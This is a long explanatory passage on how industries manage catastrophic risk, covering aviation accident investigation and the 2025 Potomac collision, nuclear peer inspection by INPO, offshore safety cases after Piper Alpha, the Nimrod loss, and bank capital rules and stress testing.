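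The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for investigating accidents. Annex 13 to its founding convention makes prevention the only purpose of an investigation and rules out assigning blame. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built can take part, which helps the lessons reach people who can change the design. Annex 13 also recommends a final report within twelve months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*).

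In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it can criticise the FAA. The law bars people from using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, according to the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025).

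The NTSB can recommend safety changes but cannot order them. The FAA can order them, for example by forbidding airlines to fly a type of aircraft until they have replaced a part, but it can also reject the NTSB's recommendations. After two mid-air collisions in 2015, the NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to use the collisions as examples in training. All three companies did, but the FAA refused. It preferred its own course on managing threats and errors, which it said every controller had completed by the end of 2017. When investigators interviewed the controllers at Washington's Reagan National Airport after a collision there in 2025, none of them recognised the name of the course's subject, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

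### The safety record

Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor, and Jan Reig Torra, a former MIT graduate student, calculated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight. Fortune (2025) and MIT News reported their figures.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
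| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Someone who took one flight a day could expect to survive about 960 years at the earliest rate and about 37,500 years at the latest. The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years.

The 2025 figures alone don't show that flying has become more dangerous. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights. The accidents killed 394 people, many more than in 2024, and IATA's measure of fatality risk rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights. But two crashes caused more than 77% of the deaths, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*. The five-year average was six fatal accidents a year, and if they happen at random at that rate, about one year in four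 will have eight or more.

The rate of all accidents, including those that only damage the aircraft, is more worrying because it has stopped falling. It was 1.32 per million flights in 2025, close to IATA's ten-year average of 1.31.

### Better reporting or better machines?

Over the same half-century, airlines bought more reliable engines, trained pilots in realistic simulators and flew under better radar coverage. The table can't show how much of the 39-fold fall in risk came from these changes and how much from reporting. Reporting could have cut the risk threefold and the other changes 13-fold, or the reverse. The figures also show no clear change after the ASRS began, since the risk fell about as fast in the following decade as it did later. They also cover the whole world, while the ASRS is American.

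Barnett and Reig Torra found that flying was far more dangerous in the poorest-performing group of countries than in the safest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same types of aircraft, so much of the gap probably comes from training, maintenance and regulation. But the risk in the poorest-performing group also roughly halved in the latest period, and some of that improvement may have come from newer aircraft. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. Well-run airlines are more likely to apply for the audit, so this difference is weak evidence of the audit's own effect.

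Learning from accidents and better equipment overlap as explanations for the improvement in safety, since investigators often identified which equipment to build. Airliners now carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, tells the pilots to climb or descend. Congress made it compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. But the system's instructions could conflict with a controller's. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, because one crew obeyed the system while the other obeyed a controller who had told them to do the opposite of what it advised. ICAO later clarified that pilots should follow the system. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the improvement came from learning, but better equipment without investigations would probably have achieved much less.

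### More than 15,000 close approaches

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying down the Potomac River past Reagan National Airport collided with an American Airlines flight that was coming in to land. The collision, at about 278 feet, killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

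The helicopter was on Route 4, which followed the river's east bank and had an altitude limit of 200 feet. Even a helicopter flying at that limit directly over the bank would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33. Controllers relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter crew twice told the controller that they had the airliner in sight.

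Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. Many of these encounters were probably harmless, because the count includes cases where pilots were keeping apart by sight, as the rules allowed. But in 85 cases the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

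The FAA had the radar data before the accident, but its staff did not routinely count close approaches. They and the airlines tracked how often the collision-avoidance system issued instructions to climb or descend. By that measure the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationwide, and it ranked 114th of 257 airports. But the system gives no instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet, where its designers expected too many false alarms. Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33 far below that height, so the most dangerous encounters did not affect the ranking.

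People did report close calls, but these made up a tiny share of the reports about the airport.

| Reports | Period | Total | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, from airline pilots | 2020–24 | 16,116 | 85 |
| Voluntary, from controllers | 2011–23 | 520 | 26 |
| Compulsory, from controllers | 2013–24 | 172,518 | 90 |

The ASRS contained another 33 such reports going back to 1988, while the Army's near-miss system contained none about the airport. The Army also didn't collect flight data from its helicopters, so it didn't know how often they flew too high. A later analysis found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights exceeded the altitude limit at some point on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened.

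Jennifer Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, set out its analysis for Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. She describes an automated FAA system that picked out 874 risky encounters around the airport over three years. FAA reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision, because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and flying close to another aircraft in plain sight did not break one. The airline whose aircraft crashed reviewed its own pilots' reports but could not see the FAA's radar data. Helicopter operators often didn't know they had set off an alarm in an airliner, because nobody told them. One operator changed its procedures once it found out.

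Better data alone might not have been enough, because some people at the FAA already understood the danger. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving Route 4. Managers refused, according to The Air Current, and the tower's operations manager later testified that the military relied on the routes for national security. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA replied that "hotspots" were for aircraft on the ground. The FAA also could not show that it had done the annual chart reviews its own rules required.

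The FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates it. When an airline ignores a hazard, a separate agency can force it to act, but the controllers were asking one part of the FAA to overrule another. Some staff also feared retaliation, and one air traffic safety specialist would speak to investigators only after she retired.

The controllers had been asking, on and off for more than a decade, for that part of Route 4 to be removed from the charts. After people died, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations within six weeks, and the FAA made the change three days later.

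### What the close approaches could have shown

Helicopters on Route 4 and a connecting route came within 1,000 feet of an airliner about 66 times a month and within 500 feet about 5.6 times a month. Halving the distance made encounters about 12 times rarer. If that pattern held at shorter distances, a helicopter would have come within about 60 feet of an airliner, roughly close enough to collide, once in 24 years.

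This estimate is very rough. If each halving made encounters only eight times rarer, there would be one collision every 8 years, and if it made them 16 times rarer, one every 61 years. Pilots who swerve at the last moment would also make collisions rarer than the pattern suggests. But even the lowest of the three estimated rates would have been alarming. As with the 737 MAX, one can compare the expected number of crashes with the FAA's limit of 0.02 for an aircraft defect. At one collision every 61 years, Route 4 would have passed that limit in about 15 months.

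Hindsight makes it easy to pick out this airport and this measure. An analyst comparing hundreds of airports in 2024 might have found similar figures elsewhere and had no obvious reason to start with Washington. But the analyst could have listed routes to move or inspect, and the controllers' proposals would have been a good reason to put Route 4 near the top.

### What the method depends on

Near misses are useful only if they resemble the accidents people want to prevent. The close approaches near Washington did, since they differed from a collision mainly in the distance between the aircraft, and they were frequent enough to count. Near misses give less warning of the many other crashes that follow a combination of failures nobody has seen before.

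Learning from accidents also depends on society surviving them. Each aviation accident is terrible for the people involved, but the rest of the industry can still apply the lessons. However, IATA is concerned that slow investigations are holding back improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

Standard designs make each lesson more valuable, because a cracked part in one aircraft is a reason to inspect thousands of others. The danger on Route 4, by contrast, came from its position next to a particular runway, so experience at other airports gave little warning of it.

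Investigators also depend on recorders. The recorders on the two aircraft showed, for example, that a brief transmission from the helicopter had blocked part of the controller's instruction to "pass behind" the airliner. Weeks after the 2026 ground stop, by contrast, officials were still waiting for the contractor's logs.

Sharing safety data also depends on companies benefiting from each other's safety. Passengers frightened by one airline's crash may avoid flying altogether, so airlines have good reason to share what they know. They and other operators send data to an FAA programme, where an outside contractor removes identifying details. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024. The Army, which had no customers to lose, did not take part, although its helicopters used the same airspace.

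### When the first accident would be intolerable

A laboratory studying a virus that could cause a pandemic meets some of these conditions. Staff can report torn gloves and needle injuries, and small outbreaks do happen. In 2004, researchers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS, and in all nine people fell ill and one died. But an outbreak of a virus that spreads more easily could kill millions before any investigator published a report, so the laboratory would have to learn enough from its near misses alone.

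Suppose a laboratory's last safeguard has a 1 in 10 chance of failing each time the others fail. On average, the laboratory would have nine near misses before its first accident, but there is a 10% chance that the accident would come before any near miss. If one shared cause could disable all the safeguards at once, there might be no near misses.

Near misses can also reassure people, as the damaged seals did before the Challenger accident. Homendy explains that pilots near Washington had kept their aircraft apart so often that controllers came to expect it, which made a failure harder to notice.

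A laboratory could learn from every near miss and still face a serious risk of an accident. If its last safeguard initially failed once in 10 times, and staff halved that chance after every near miss, the chance of ever having an accident would be about 19%. More than half of that risk would come from the first test of the safeguard. Starting with a safeguard that failed once in 100 times would reduce the total to about 2%. Most of the protection would therefore have to be in place before there were any near misses to learn from.

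## Peer inspection and safety cases in nuclear power and offshore oil

Nuclear and offshore oil companies can't rely on learning from accidents as airlines did, because a single meltdown or blowout does so much damage. American nuclear companies instead send experts to inspect each other's plants. Offshore oil companies in Britain have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Both methods can expose weaknesses before an accident, but it is hard to show that either has prevented a disaster.

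### Inspectors from other plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examines INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where it also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided writing its reports as checklists because it didn't want managers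 to treat safety as ticking boxes.

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a rating scale for plants that runs from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose safety margin has shrunk substantially. INPO gives each rating privately to the company's chief executive. At a conference each November, INPO's president then shows all the chief executives the ratings of every plant. When the oil spill commission reported, about 40% of plants had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the rating on the spot at the conference. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

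Good ratings also earn plants lower premiums from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, which can see the ratings. No company has tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and might lose its cover.

Keeping the ratings private probably makes managers more willing to admit problems. But it also prevents independent researchers from testing the ratings as forecasts, by checking whether plants rated 4 go on to have more trouble than plants rated 1.

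### Why companies police each other

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known explanation of why INPO worked. Before Three Mile Island, utilities had largely kept to themselves. The accident convinced their executives that a meltdown at one badly run plant could ruin every utility.

Suppose an industry has 26 companies, and one of them saves $10 million a year by neglecting maintenance. The neglect adds a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that would cost that company $5 billion and each of the other 25 companies $2 billion in shutdowns and new rules. The careless company's expected loss is $5 million a year, so it comes out ahead. The other companies' expected losses total $50 million a year, so they would gain by paying for inspections that stop the neglect. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each American reactor.

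INPO's inspectors cannot close a plant, even when the industry has a shared interest in fixing it. In December 1984 INPO began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. It sent more inspectors and sterner letters but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC, the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first report. The case established INPO's reputation, but it also shows how much INPO depended on the regulator.

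David Victor, a public policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that companies in other industries also regulate themselves partly because they know the government might otherwise impose more onerous rules. A regulator can lean too heavily on the industry's own inspectors. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself."

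The balance between INPO and the NRC may be shifting. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that NRC chair Ho Nieh called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also justified plans for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC becomes less able to spot a bad plant and close it, operators will have less reason to act on INPO's warnings.

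Several start-ups developing new reactors have also held back from joining INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). An accident at a start-up would hurt the established companies whether or not the start-up had joined, but a start-up with no running plants has less to lose from an accident elsewhere.

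### Did the plants become safer?

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, according to INPO, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had also fallen sevenfold. Fewer shutdowns matter for safety because each one puts demands on the emergency equipment.

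It is harder to tell how much of this improvement came from INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Because every American nuclear utility joined, there are no similar companies outside INPO for comparison.

Inspectors also missed at least one serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and made every plant study the case. The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted both bodies for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

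INPO now also monitors plants between inspections. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, INPO's head of industry strategy, says that INPO aims to halve, over the ten years from 2020, the number of events that could be precursors to something worse, and that the industry has beaten the target every year. That is encouraging if plants report as fully as before. Goodhart's law is a reason to check, because managers whose standing depends on a low count may become less willing to classify an event as serious.

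Deregulation offered a better test of whether commercial pressure makes plants less safe. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that competed on price, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that utilities kept, so that improvements common to both groups would not be attributed to the sales. She found that safety improved after the sales, while the reactors generated more electricity.

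Hausman argues that an owner selling power in a competitive market loses money whenever a reactor stops, so it has good reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. A utility with regulated prices, by contrast, could often pass its costs on to customers. In her summary for the London School of Economics (Hausman, 2014), she warned that the estimates were noisy, that nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that the result depended on a regulator able to close unsafe plants. She also thought that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

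Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither the original analysis nor the reanalysis found that safety got worse, which is evidence against the original fear, but it is much less certain that competition improved safety. Since both groups of reactors belonged to INPO throughout, the comparison can't show what INPO contributed.

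### Fukushima and the captured regulator

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's inquiry concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made.

In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, while the company had planned for about 6. Managers doubted the geological assumptions behind the calculation and asked for more study. The inquiry into the 2011 accident found that regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could knock out all power at the plant, but had not made TEPCO protect it.

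The inquiry attributed this to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the companies knew far more about the plants than its staff did. When regulators decided that plants did not have to prepare for a long loss of all power, they asked the companies to write the justification.

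The 2008 calculation was less conclusive than it looks in hindsight, and Japanese courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether TEPCO's executives should have acted on it. But watertight doors and generators on higher ground would have cost far less than a meltdown, so even a small chance of such a tsunami could have justified them.

Fukushima is also a problem for Rees's explanation. Japanese companies were hostages of each other too, and within 14 months of the accident every reactor in the country had shut down. Yet the inquiry found that the companies had worked together to resist stricter rules. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but also to play down dangers that would be expensive to fix. INPO tries to avoid this conflict by staying out of lobbying and publicity for nuclear power.

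TEPCO belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which runs similar peer reviews worldwide. Peer reviewers are good at noticing when one plant is run worse than others, but they may share their industry's assumptions. None of the 12 inspection areas that INPO listed in 2007 dealt specifically with the size of the floods or earthquakes that might strike a site.

### An INPO for oil?

In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. About a month earlier, reviewers had surveyed the crew and judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". In the same survey, 46% of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. BP, which was in charge of the well, had reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But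 its Texas City refinery had exploded in 2005, killing 15 people, and investigators found that managers there had focused on preventing ordinary workplace injuries instead of explosions.

The oil spill commission wanted the industry to set up its own version of INPO, alongside stronger government oversight. It recognised that this would be harder than in nuclear power. Nuclear companies run a few standard designs at fixed sites, whereas drilling rigs move between very different wells and use technology that companies want to keep from competitors. The commission also insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had long lobbied against stricter safety rules. The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety within that institute in 2011.

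### Piper Alpha and the duty to make a case

Britain had changed its own approach after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988. Maintenance workers on the North Sea platform had removed a safety valve from a pump and put a temporary cover over the opening. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire. The disaster killed 165 of the crew and two rescuers.

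A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and had not noticed how poorly its system for controlling maintenance work operated. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. Existing law set detailed rules for equipment, and a company could follow them without anyone asking whether the whole platform would survive a major gas leak. Cullen recommended that each operator be required to identify the major hazards and demonstrate that it had controlled them, and that responsibility for safety move away from the government department that promoted oil production. Both changes became law, and an operator now needs the regulator to accept its safety case before it can run a platform.

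A safety case consists of a claim the operator wants the regulator to believe, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, an operator might claim that everyone in the living quarters would survive a gas fire in the compressor area next door, then break this claim into three smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
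|---|---|---|
| Valves will cut off the gas within a minute | Monthly valve tests | Could gas still arrive from other platforms? |
| The wall will hold back fire for 60 minutes | Furnace test of a sample panel | Would it survive an explosion? |
| Everyone can leave within 25 minutes | Four evacuation drills | Did anyone test the route in smoke? |

The argument is that the fire will soon run out of fuel, and even if it doesn't, people will have 35 minutes to spare. Each piece of evidence may be accurate, but the conclusion depends on assumptions the tests didn't cover. At Piper Alpha, the fire walls were not built to withstand an explosion, smoke kept people from the lifeboats, and the other platforms kept pumping. An inspector who checks the wall against a rule may find nothing wrong with it, but a reviewer who follows the argument has a reason to ask about explosions.

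Long arguments can also be weaker than they look. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of three independent supporting claims, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. With ten such claims, it falls to about 60%. A false claim doesn't always lead to deaths, because another safeguard may still work, but an argument with many plausible claims can easily contain a serious mistake.

### The Nimrod

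On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel leaking onto a very hot air duct. Engineers had created the danger decades earlier by adding equipment to the aircraft, including the in-flight refuelling system.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had completed the year before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review of the accident, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had been little more than a paper exercise. The people responsible assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they set out to document that assumption instead of testing it. They identified a risk of fire in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably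 started, but badly underestimated it. BAE Systems left many other hazards unresolved when it presented the work as finished. The Ministry of Defence accepted the work, and an outside company that was supposed to provide independent advice did not prevent this.

Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. If he was right, the actual safety case may have done harm, because the finished document gave officials a reason to stop looking. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who distinguishes safety from reliability, has argued that the method itself creates this risk, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have analysts look for ways it could be unsafe.

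### How good is the evidence for safety cases?

No controlled study has shown that safety cases reduce major accidents. Piper Alpha was the only platform disaster of its scale in British waters in the roughly 25 years of offshore production before safety cases became mandatory, and there has been none in the more than 30 years since. But even if the risk had stayed at one disaster every 25 years, the chance of 30 years without one would have been about 30% (e^(−30/25) ≈ 0.30). Britain changed its regulator at the same time, and operators fitted valves that could cut off the gas pipelines, so even a real improvement might have had little to do with safety cases.

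Serious failures have also continued on platforms with safety cases. In November 2003 a corroded gas line broke on BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea and flooded it with methane. The day was windy, nothing ignited the gas, and nobody died. BP admitted breaking the law by letting the pipes corrode and paid a $290,000 fine. Oberon Houston, a BP engineer on the platform that day, told the oil spill commission that the company was preparing to sell the field and was running it at minimum cost. A safety case that assumes workers will inspect the pipes can be correct when it is written and become false when managers later cut the maintenance budget.

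Defenders of safety cases reply that the evidence for detailed rules is no better. Rules also require someone to foresee the hazard, which is difficult when every platform is different and the technology keeps changing. Shell has adopted safety cases for its American drilling although US law does not require them. One of its executives told the commission that they show how the company identifies hazards, what barriers it relies on and who must maintain each one. Engineers can use that information even if nobody can prove that the whole platform is safe.

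Defenders also say that the Nimrod accident shows what happens when safety cases are done badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and write them with the people who operate the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. His advice is reasonable, but if supporters blame every failure on poor execution, no accident could count against the method. The regulator also has to be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one, which the Ministry of Defence could not do.

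Researchers could test how well reviewers judge safety cases, without waiting for accidents. They could take real safety cases, plant serious errors in some of them, and measure how many errors reviewers find and how often they object to sound arguments. If experienced reviewers missed half of the planted errors, a regulator's acceptance of a safety case would be weak evidence that the platform was safe.

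## Protection that does not depend on a dated forecast

A safety case covers only the hazards its writers thought of. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people often gain more by preparing to cope with harms that nobody foresaw. He distinguished anticipation, which means preventing a particular harm, from resilience, which means absorbing a harm, learning from it and recovering. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight but more general resources, such as money, knowledge and good communications, that people can apply to whatever goes wrong.

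### When to prevent and when to prepare

Suppose a town can afford either a flood wall or a better emergency service. Over the next 30 years, the wall would prevent all flood damage, while the emergency service would reduce the damage from any disaster, including floods, by 30%. Each disaster would otherwise cost $100 million. If the town expects 0.2 floods and 0.4 other disasters in that time, the wall saves $20 million on average and the emergency service $18 million. If it expects 0.1 floods and 0.5 other disasters, the wall saves only $10 million and the service still saves $18 million. The wall is the better buy when floods make up more than 30% of the expected damage, so the town has to know a good deal about its flood risk to justify building the wall.

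Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, held that resilience is usually better than prevention, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Irreversible harm is the clearest exception. The emergency service saves 30% because people can treat the injured and rebuild houses. If the disaster were the extinction of a species, the service would save almost nothing, and prevention would be worth more even with a modest chance of success.

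Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that its supporters ignore the harm that precautions can do. Their objection is a good reason to compare the harms of taking a precaution with the harms of not taking it, including whether each can be reversed. A government that bans a chemical and finds ten years later that it is harmless can lift the ban, having lost ten years of its use, but it cannot undo permanent damage from a chemical it permitted.

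### A bank that can afford to lose money

Bank capital is one of the simplest forms of resilience. Capital, or equity, is funding that belongs to the bank's owners, so the bank does not have to repay it. It equals the bank's assets minus its debts.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $100 million | $100 million |
| Deposits and other debts | $96 million | $90 million |
| Equity | $4 million | $10 million |
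| Equity after a 5% loss on assets | −$1 million | $5 million |
| Equity after a 12% loss on assets | −$8 million | −$2 million |

After a 5% loss, Bank A owes more than it owns, while Bank B can still pay everyone. The arithmetic is the same whether the loss comes from bad mortgages, fraud or a war, so a regulator can require 10% equity without predicting the cause or the date. The regulator still has to judge how large a loss to prepare for, since a 12% loss would ruin both banks.

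Owners often prefer less equity. If each bank makes a profit of $1 million, Bank A's owners earn 25% on their money and Bank B's earn 10%. But when Bank A fails, part of the loss falls on its depositors or the government.

### Stopping runs and panics

Capital alone can't stop a run. The bank in the earlier example of a self-fulfilling forecast had more assets than debts but could not raise cash fast enough. Government deposit insurance gives depositors less reason to run. A central bank can also lend to a bank that is solvent but short of cash. If the bank in the example could borrow enough against its loans, it could pay every depositor without selling those loans. Both protections can encourage recklessness, because insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money. Governments therefore combine them with capital rules.

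Stock exchanges use trading halts to interrupt panics. American exchanges introduced them after October 1987, when share prices fell by more than 20% in one day. Now a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. In the example of the 20 funds that had to sell because of their risk limits, a pause would give other investors time to work out why prices were falling and find money to buy.

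Trading halts can also make panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the market reached the limit. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then dropped the rule. It is hard to say how much of the selling the halts caused, but setting the two limits so close together probably added to it.

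### Simple rules and complex ones

A regulator who requires capital also has to decide how to measure it. The leverage ratio divides equity by total assets. A risk-weighted ratio divides equity by a total in which safer assets count for less. Suppose a bank has $4 million in equity, $60 million in mortgages and $40 million in government bonds. Its leverage ratio is 4%. If mortgages count at 50% and government bonds at zero, its risk-weighted assets are $30 million and its risk-weighted ratio is about 13%.

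Andrew Haldane, then head of financial stability at the Bank of England, thought regulators relied too much on risk weights. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) describe how the international Basel rules grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. By then a large bank's risk models could contain millions of estimated numbers, often based on less than 30 years of data. With so many numbers and so short a record, a model can easily be fitted to chance events rather than lasting patterns.

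To test this, they took about 100 of the world's largest banks, of which 37 failed or needed government help in the 2008 crisis. The risk-weighted ratios of these 37 had not differed significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios had been significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average. Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better. Yang studied 417 bank failures and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios were useful for smaller ones.

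Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, repeated the comparison with 116 large banks, 42 of which had failed. The leverage ratio signalled failure best with a threshold of 4.15%, below which a bank was flagged. The share of failed banks flagged minus the share of survivors flagged was about 40 percentage points for the leverage ratio and 22 for the risk-weighted ratio. But they chose the thresholds after seeing which banks failed, and the risk-weighted ratios came from the first Basel rules, which had only a few risk categories. The results are good evidence for the leverage ratio but hardly test the complex models that Haldane criticised most.

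Critics reply that a simple rule is easier to game. If a government bond and a risky loan require the same capital, a bank at its leverage limit can raise its expected profit by selling the bond and making the loan. Haldane and Madouros concede the point, an instance of Goodhart's law. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio predicted failure less well among American banks, which already had to meet a leverage limit. This is consistent with some of those banks having gamed the limit.

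Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, studied a large sample of EU banks and concluded that a leverage limit leads the banks it constrains to take slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than offsets this. Banks can also game complex rules, especially if they build the risk models themselves. Using both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted capital ratio is sensible because a bank that swaps bonds for risky loans to get around the first will look worse on the second. The level of the requirement matters too. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in the crisis, while the new international minimum was 3%.

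### Three tests of stress testing

A stress test calculates whether an institution would survive a specified adverse scenario. In the 2026 US test, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The Federal Reserve (2026) applied this scenario to 32 banks and emphasized that it was not a forecast. A stress test therefore needs no date or probability, but it can miss a danger that is not in the scenario.

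The first case makes stress testing look most effective. In early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks were solvent. Officials tested the 19 largest and announced in May that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Confidence improved, and most of the banks raised the money from private investors. Frame, Gerardi and Willen point out in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. Without this promise, publishing the shortfalls might have started runs on the weakest banks. The test's success is therefore weak evidence that its loss estimates were accurate.

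Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion in American mortgages, had been taking a stress test since 2002. Economists including Joseph Stiglitz had concluded that if the companies met its standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both reported more capital than the test required in every quarter until June 2008. In September the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

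Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that dealt with ordinary 30-year mortgages and found several reasons why it gave no warning.

- The regulator had estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Actual defaults in the crisis were four to five times what it predicted.
- The scenario had house prices falling by 11%, compared with 18% in reality, and only after rising slightly for two and a half years.
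- The test covered only mortgages already on the companies' books. More than half of those that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so tests before then could not include them.
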